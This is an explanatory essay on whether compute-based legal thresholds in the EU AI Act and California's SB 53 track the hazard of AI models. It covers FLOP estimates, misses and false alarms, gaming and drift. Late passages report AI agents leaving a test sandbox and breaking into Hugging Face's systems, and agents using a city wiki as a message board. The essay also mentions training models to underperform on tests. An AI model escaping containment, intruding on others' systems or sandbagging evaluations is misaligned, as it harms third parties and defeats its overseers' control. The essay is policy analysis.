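# Do size-based thresholds track the hazard of AI models?

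## What a size threshold is and what it would mean for it to track hazard

A size threshold is a legal rule that applies to a firm, plant or product once it exceeds a set size. Most fields of regulation have such rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from record-keeping duties. Since 2023 governments have also applied size thresholds to artificial intelligence (AI) models, measuring size by the amount of arithmetic used to build the model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

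The number of operations is a measurable proxy for danger, which is hard to measure. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a line at a single point, and a threshold has to rest on what people can measure even where they cannot fully measure the risk. How much these limits matter depends on what the number counts and what lawmakers want it to represent.

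### Training compute and parameter count

The AI models these laws address are large collections of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest measure of a model's size is its parameter count. Most AI laws use training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

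FLOP in this sense is a total, not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, show how to convert speed to a total with the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

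Developers can estimate the total before they start, with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters that are active for each token, and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

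Two invented models show what the formula does. One is "dense", which means that every token passes through all of its parameters. It has 400 billion of them and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

On A100 chips running at their full rated speed, that is ten weeks' work for about 19,000 chips. The other is a mixture-of-experts model, whose parameters sit in many separate blocks, with each token passing through only a few. It has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and it trains on the same data:

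6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

So the model with more parameters uses a tenth as much compute as the other. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover only the model with fewer parameters, while a threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover only the one with more.

Differences in training data can also make a smaller model take more compute than a larger one. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes several real but unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. The Commission prefers compute to parameter count partly because compute reflects both the model's size and the amount of data in a single number.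 It still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

The count itself is slightly imprecise. The guidelines let a developer use the formula, or multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Either way, the estimate may be off by 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. This error matters for a model close to the threshold, but it is small compared with the tenfold difference that the choice between a dense and a mixture-of-experts design can make.

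### Hazard, risk and the chain between them and compute

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, gives the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the definition of risk to an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. Usage varies slightly, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies "hazard" to events and activities. For a model, the useful sense of "hazard" is the harm it could cause or enable, regardless of how likely that harm is.

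A model that can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computers is equally hazardous whether the developer keeps it on a locked server or posts it for anyone to download, but the risk is much higher if it is posted. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes the relation as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. Posting the model raises exposure, and better defences at the hospital lower vulnerability.

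Neither of those changes affects training compute, which measures only the computation used to make the model. Bommasani and colleagues object that compute predicts risk poorly, since it leaves out how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. This is a sound objection to using compute as a measure of risk, but it would apply equally to a perfect measure of hazard. Whether compute tracks hazard is a narrower question, and a fairer test of a number that is known before release.

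Even so, compute is linked to hazard through several steps. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say that more compute goes with lower "loss" (the amount of error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability (what the model can do), and greater capability with greater risk. Only the link from compute to loss is smooth enough for researchers to have fitted equations to it, known as scaling laws. Capability can arrive in jumps. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, early versions of the language model GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability then appeared at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A capability may also be fairly harmless, as with a model that transcribes speech superbly.

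Each link in the chain loses some information. Suppose, for illustration, that each quantity correlates with the next at 0.8 and that the errors at each link are independent. Compute would then correlate with capability at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and with risk at about 0.51. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They also report that capability can improve with little added compute. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, usually adds about 1% to the training compute, while improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in it. Researchers dispute how strong the links are in practice, and Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no consensus among them on whether thresholds should use compute at all.

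"Tracking" can also mean either that compute ranks models in roughly the right order of hazard or that the legal threshold sits at the right place in that ranking. A law needs both, but the first might hold without the second. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), a study of how to flag illicit financial transactions, makes the same point about its own field, where a badly placed threshold can do damage even when the model behind it still ranks cases well.

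### Misses, false alarms and what the line is for

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out three assumptions that any compute threshold rests on: that someone can reliably measure or report the compute, that the threshold separates higher-risk from lower-risk systems, and that it will continue to do so. A threshold can therefore fail in four ways. A miss is a hazardous model that falls below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless model that falls above it. Gaming occurs when developers change a model's size, structure or reporting to stay under the threshold. Drift occurs when the level of hazard that the threshold represents slowly changes.

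Suppose 10 of 100 hypothetical models are hazardous, and a size threshold puts 20 models above the line, 8 of them hazardous. The 2 hazardous models below the line are misses, and the 12 non-hazardous models above it are false alarms.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Below the line | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The threshold catches 8 of the 10 hazardous models, or 80%. Of the 20 models it catches, 8 are hazardous, or 40%. People arguing about a threshold often cite one of these figures to rebut the other, though both describe the same threshold. The 40% is well above chance, since 20 models picked at random would include only 2 hazardous ones on average. It also depends on how common hazardous models are. If only 5 of the 100 models were hazardous and the threshold had the same error rates, it would still catch 80% of them,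 but only about 24% of the models above it would be hazardous.

Whether such a line is good enough depends on what happens to the 20 models. If the threshold is a filter, a developer whose model crosses it notifies the regulator and runs tests, and the results determine what else the developer must do. If the threshold is the final test, crossing it determines the developer's duties without further inquiry. Most writers on the subject want a filter. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and less final duties than better ones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as an easy first screen, if lawmakers use it at all. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers compute thresholds a useful pre-screen but says they cannot govern what happens after training.

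False alarms matter less when the threshold is a filter, because the 12 harmless models go through a round of testing and are then released from further duties. Under a final test, they would carry the full duties permanently. This difference affects where the line should go. Suppose that a lower line would put 40 models above it, including all 10 hazardous ones. It would eliminate the 2 misses but add 18 false alarms, raising the total from 12 to 30. The lower line is therefore worth having if one miss harms society more than nine false alarms. That is easy to believe when a false alarm means a few weeks of testing, but less obvious when it means permanent and expensive obligations. The same regulator could reasonably choose the lower line as a filter and the higher one as a final test, and Heim and Koessler recommend stricter requirements at higher thresholds.

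Using the threshold only as a filter for further testing does not fix its misses. Testing can release the 12 harmless models the threshold caught, but it cannot find the 2 hazardous ones below the line, because nobody tests those. However good the evaluations are, the system as a whole catches at most 80% of the hazardous models unless the law gives regulators another way to reach the rest. Defenders of compute thresholds often answer criticism by saying that the number is only a first screen. That addresses complaints about harmless models caught by mistake, but not complaints about dangerous models that are missed.

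### Gaming and drift

The table treats the models as fixed, but developers know where the threshold is and can change their models in response. Some of these changes are welcome. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cuts it to 9 × 10^24 to stay below the European threshold. With the same design and methods, the resulting model will be less capable, and so probably less hazardous. Heim and Koessler count this among the strengths of compute as a metric. Similarly, a company that sells its riskiest business to get below a size limit avoids the rule by becoming smaller and safer, which is close to what the rule was for.

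Other ways of avoiding a threshold change only the measurement. If the threshold is based on parameters, a developer could "prune" a model by removing parameters that contribute little, and keep most of its abilities. If it is based on test scores, the developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Compute is harder to manipulate in this way, but the accounting rules leave some room. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) need not count the compute that trained the large one, although it must count the compute used to generate any private training data. The small model may then be more capable than one would expect from its counted compute.

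Statisticians look for avoidance by checking whether firms or products cluster just under a threshold, a pattern called bunching. Bunching shows that the threshold changed behaviour, but not whether the firms or products just under it became less hazardous or only began to measure smaller.

Companies can avoid a rule by deciding that it does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and very few reported that they were. Outsiders could in principle check a developer's compute, because data centre owners can see how much a customer uses. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report.

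A size threshold can also drift away from hazard without anyone intending it. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, which means researchers can get the same capability from less compute. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have been worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, matching the capability of the hypothetical dense model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take 1.8 × 10^25 after nine months and 9 × 10^24 after eighteen, so an equally hazardous model would then fall below the European threshold. After three years it would take 2.25 × 10^24, a sixteenth of the original compute.

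Regulators could lower the line to keep pace, but there is also pressure to raise it. As compute gets cheaper, smaller organisations cross a fixed line. Heim and Koessler point out that this changes who is covered without changing the hazard of a model at the line. They also expect that as researchers learn more, some models above the line will turn out to be harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, proposes using the line to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of following a fixed level of capability. That aim is workable and makes drift easier to manage, but it differs from tracking hazard, because the twentieth most advanced model might be harmless in one year and dangerous in another.

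### Triggers that do not depend on the size of the model

Lawmakers have alternatives to a size trigger. An activity-based trigger depends on what someone does, such as using AI in hiring, which the European Union's AI Act regulates. An entity-based trigger depends on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. A capability trigger depends on what tests show a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software.

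A capability trigger is the most closely tied to hazard, and its main drawback is timing. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting for a model, but it can test the model only once it exists. A duty to guard the model against theft during training, for example, would come too late if it depended on test results.

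## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies stricter rules to some general-purpose AI models based on their capability, and it treats training compute as evidence of that capability. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Providers, the companies that put such models on the European market, generally have to document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP starts out in this stricter class, but its provider can argue for its removal, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute.

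### From capability to a number

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities" that could significantly affect the European market, for instance by harming public health or security on a large scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this level is not fixed and will change as models improve. A model could therefore lose its high-impact status because other models overtook it, even if it could still do as much harm as before.

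Article 51 supplements this test with a presumption based on size. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the line. The provider reports the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains its method. A provider whose estimate is below the line has to keep tracking its compute, since any later training adds to the total.

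Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can contest the classification by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, supported by measured or forecast scores on standard tests. The provider carries the burden of proof, and under the guidelines its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider cannot get a model out of the class with safeguards, such as a promise to filter its answers. To that extent, the procedure is a test of hazard rather than risk. The stricter duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument.

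The Commission can designate a model below the line for the stricter class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page shows that the list opens with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, which all concern how the developer built the model. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* also mentions the kinds of input and output that the model handles. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model below the line may also pose systemic risk through its reach, or through "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. A provider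 can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act also directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

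### What the Commission counts

A provider must generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run on general data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges existing models or starts from one, it counts the compute used to train those too. It can leave out tests of the model, failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers during training. It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

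These rules can determine whether a developer near the line must notify the Commission. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. If it had found identical data already published on the internet, it would count only 8 × 10^24 and would not have to notify, although the resulting model would be the same.

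Ansari points out that compute used after a model's release does not count toward the line, even though a developer can get more capability from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers.

The guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to identify general-purpose models. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about this much compute. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the examples below 10^23 were non-commercial research models and did not represent what the Act should cover.

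Compute is also only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech or predict the weather is not a general-purpose model. The stricter class at the 10^25 line contains only general-purpose models, so a narrow model stays outside it, however much compute it took to train and however hazardous its speciality.

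### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification makes a significant difference. Its indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 for an original model in the stricter class and a third of 10^23 for any other.

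A security company might use 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train an existing model further to find software flaws. If the original model required 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or 10^25, so the company does not become a provider. If the original developer keeps its figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. The modification exceeds this limit, so the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. The modified model is the same in both cases, and only the company's knowledge differs.

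A model can also cross 10^25 in this way without anyone having to report it. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The second company is not a provider under the indicator, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model remains below the line. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

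The gap is probably small for now, since few modifications are this large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents this as support for innovation. But the one-third rule is a weak measure of hazard, because ordinary fine-tuning stays far below the limit and Ansari finds that it can remove the safeguards inside a model.

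### Where the number came from and how many models exceed it

The Act gives reasons for having a threshold but no calculation that leads to 10^25. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page, calls for an "initial threshold" that changes over time and is used alongside capability tests. It also says thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from August 2026, says neither the European figure nor the American 10^26 has a strong technical basis.

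The timing suggests that lawmakers set the threshold near the training compute of the largest models that then existed. The research group Epoch AI counts publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and its count starts with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Lawmakers reached a political agreement on the Act that December. The expense of training also kept the number of such models small. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned) cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a training run of this size cost $7 million to $10 million.

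By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts future counts by estimating how much computing capacity will be available for AI and dividing the share used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Its ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The Center for Data Innovation reports a separate projection by Epoch AI for the 10^26 line.

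| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 (GPT-4) | 0 | Count |
| February 2025 | | 1 (Grok 3) | Count |
| June 2025 | 33 | | Count |
| By 2027 | | about 30 | Epoch AI forecast |
| End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning forecast |
| By 2030 | | more than 200 | Epoch AI forecast |

In October 2026, Rijo still cited the count from June 2025. Without a firm figure for 2026, the best way to check the 10^25 forecast is to look at the pace it implies. The first 33 models appeared over 27 months, or about 15 a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take 20 a year, which is only slightly faster, while reaching 306 would take 78 a year. Kumar and Manning expect growth to accelerate and think their median projections are probably too low, because the database they used leaves out some models. The count therefore looks quite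 likely to reach the low end of their range, but reaching the high end would require a large acceleration that the 2025 count cannot confirm.

The two forecasts for 10^26 are compatible. If the number of models grows at a steady rate between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030, it will be between 55 and 105 at the end of 2028, depending on whether those figures are for the start or the end of the year. Both ends of that range are within Kumar and Manning's range.

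None of these figures is exactly the number of models the Act covers. Some models may never reach the European market. The Commission also treats everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as a single model, so several products with different names may count as one.

### How growing budgets move the line down the ranking

A fixed line covers more models each year partly because developers keep spending more on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for the leading systems has doubled about every six months. As a rough check, the table dates the first model above 10^25 to March 2023 and the first above 10^26 to February 2025, a tenfold rise in 23 months, or a doubling every seven months.

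If the largest training run was exactly at the line in March 2023 and growth continued at one of these rates, the largest run in September 2026 would use 64 to 128 times the threshold. This is an extrapolation, but even a much slower rate would leave a wide gap. A new model just above 10^25 would have used about 1% to 2% as much compute as the largest run, and the law would still presume that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

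Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The review matters more than the new number because compute doubles every six or seven months, so a tenfold increase offsets only 20 to 23 months of growth.

Most of the trailing models are probably false alarms under the Act's relative definition, but it is less clear whether they are if the line is meant to pick out hazardous models. Because algorithms have improved, a model far behind the leaders may be more hazardous than GPT-4 was when lawmakers had models like it in mind. Calling such a model a false alarm in this second sense would require evidence that it cannot do serious harm, which its rank among other models does not provide.

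### The position in late 2026

The Union amended the Act in 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Article 51, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the line at 10^25. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's page for that article does not link to one. A complete list would show how many models the law covers and whether the Commission has added any that fall below the line.

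Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's statement on its enforcement powers describes technical discussions with providers as its first choice, with these powers held in reserve.

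The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, mostly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. That figure counts providers of general-purpose models of any size, so it gives little indication of how many models exceed 10^25. The requests make it riskier to misreport compute, because the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.

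Cornelißen's chronology of August and September also includes an incident report from OpenAI after its AI agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The chronology lists no designation of a model below the line and no decision on a provider's rebuttal. So far, attention has gone to companies that are already well known to the Commission or easy to identify.

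### How far rebuttal and designation repair the errors

Rebuttal can correct many false alarms. The further the leading models are above the threshold, the easier it should be for a trailing provider to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which favours models just above it. But each provider has to make its own case and comply in the meantime, so a small developer may find it simpler to accept the duties or train a smaller model.

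Timing also limits this remedy, because a provider presents its arguments with its notification and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. Article 52 provides for later reassessment of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII, but not of models that entered the class by crossing 10^25. A model that was among the leaders in 2025 could therefore remain in the stricter class long after others have overtaken it. This may be acceptable to a regulator concerned with hazard, since the model can still do whatever it could do before.

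Rebuttal could also release dangerous models from the class, because showing that a model is less advanced than the leaders does not show that it is safe. Suppose a model is well behind the leaders overall but good enough at finding software flaws to help criminals break into hospital computer systems. Its provider could ask for its release because it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission could refuse if it considered the model's abilities in that one area advanced enough, or could designate the model later because of its impact.

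Designation is the only one of these tools that can apply to a hazardous model below the line, and it depends on the Commission learning about the model. Providers don't have to notify the Commission of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, however capable it is. The Commission can ask for its documentation, but providers of open-source models below the line are exempt from preparing most of it. The Commission may also learn about a model from the scientific panel, which can issue alerts, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

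However, the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 is right, a unit of that size would have three to nine models above the line per staff member, in addition to any it examined below the line.

Designation also comes late. A provider that crosses 10^25 may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, but a designated provider takes on the stricter duties only when it learns of the decision. If it has already posted the model for anyone to download, securing its own copy will do little to prevent misuse.

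The legal standard also limits which models the Commission can designate. The Commission must find that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The impact criterion gives it some room to designate a less capable model that many people use. But the capability criterion rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model below the line could be as hazardous as the most advanced models of 2023 and still not meet it.

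## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face incident

California's line is ten times higher than the European one and harder to adjust. State officials cannot apply the law to a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP, and a developer above the line cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill to use the number, SB 1047, in September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. A state official later said the incident fell short of the law's threshold for reporting.

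### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

The California Legislature defined a covered model in SB 1047 as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The compute figure came from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. Developers of covered models would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way of shutting them down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

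At first the two conditions would have covered much the same models. Jack Clark's rough estimate of $7 million to $10 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP implies $70 million to $100 million for 10^26. But if the price of compute halved, a run of 10^26 would cost $50 million at most, and a developer would have to use at least 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied. A cost floor protects smaller companies as compute gets cheaper, but it also raises the effective compute threshold while better algorithms make the models below it more capable.

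Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill in a letter to Newsom, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom criticised the size threshold, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

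The point about small models is correct, since a size threshold can miss hazardous ones, but it is a weak reason for a veto that left both small and large models unregulated. The point about high-risk settings concerns risk more than hazard, and it would favour rules on uses, such as hiring or medicine.

### What the 2025 expert report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, which Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They compared thresholds based on four kinds of measure: features of the developer, such as number of employees; the cost of building the model, including training compute; the model's performance on tests; and its impact, such as how many people use it. They considered general developer-level thresholds mostly undesirable, because a small company can build a powerful model and a large one may do little with AI. Of the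 cost measures, they found compute the most attractive, but for most purposes they wanted lawmakers to combine it with other measures.

They also recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. Changing the number corrects only some kinds of error. If every model needs half as much compute as before for the same capability, halving the threshold restores the old coverage. But no single number separates the hazardous models from the rest if some developers get their gains from distillation, or from letting a finished model reason for longer, while others train bigger models.

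### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 kept the compute threshold and dropped the minimum cost. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

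A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much compute itself. The law can therefore apply before a model is finished. But because a single developer must use that much compute, the law has the same kind of gap as the European rules on modification. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is above the line, but neither company has used enough to count as a frontier developer.

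A second threshold, based on revenue, determines which developers have the heavier duties. These fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 FLOP | None |
| Model above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a basic transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
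| Model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, report on assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

Legislators added the revenue threshold late. In July 2025, committee analysts in the California Assembly said that a threshold of $100 million would avoid over-burdening smaller startups. By September it had risen to $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it has little to do with hazard. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties. Bommasani and colleagues saw this weakness in developer-level thresholds. Combining compute with revenue also differs from the combination they wanted, because a developer's revenue adds no information about the model and can only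 remove duties from a developer that the compute threshold already covers.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models, but he later signed SB 53, which does the same. The best defence of SB 53's threshold is that the law imposes lighter duties. It has no mandatory audits and no shutdown requirement, so covering a safe model by mistake burdens its developer much less than it would have under SB 1047. Lighter duties don't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold, so Newsom's warning about small, dangerous models applies equally to SB 53.

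### The annual review

Lawmakers expected the definitions to become outdated. On signing the bill, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates every year. The first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, are to cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department could in principle propose a measure other than compute, as the expert group had wanted, but it cannot make the change itself.

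SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 (California Assembly, 2025) would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. Under SB 53 as enacted, the Legislature must amend the law to make either change, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act.

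The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, mostly approves of SB 53 but doubts that the line will last. Its article *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that, as algorithms improve, efficient new models will escape the law while older, inefficient ones are still flagged. The article assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, about half the pace that researchers have estimated for language models. The department's first recommendation is due 15 months after the signing of SB 53. By then, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 5 × 10^25 at the slower rate and 3 × 10^25 at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, a developer could match the least capable models the law originally covered while staying below its threshold.

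### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study on implementing California's SB 53, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute.

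New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and, like SB 1047, a cost floor of $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. In March 2026 New York dropped the cost floor and the distillation rule, which brought its definition close to California's.

Removing the cost floor should reduce misses, because a developer that crosses 10^26 cheaply is no longer exempt. The loss of the distillation clause may add misses, since a distilled model's own training compute can stay far below the line. The amendment simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but the distillation clause had been a useful correction to the compute count.

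### The incident and the duty to report it

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model had left the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

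Snow was probably referring to the kind of incident when he used the word "threshold", although in AI law it usually means the compute figure. Mission Local, which reported the testimony, does not quote him naming a part of the law. But a spokesperson for his office told the site that the law does not aim to capture every security breach at an AI company. That explanation is about the kind of incident and would make little sense if the problem were the size of the models.

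The most detailed legal analysis also concentrates on the kind of incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, go through the four categories that the law recognises. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this results in death or bodily injury;
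- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
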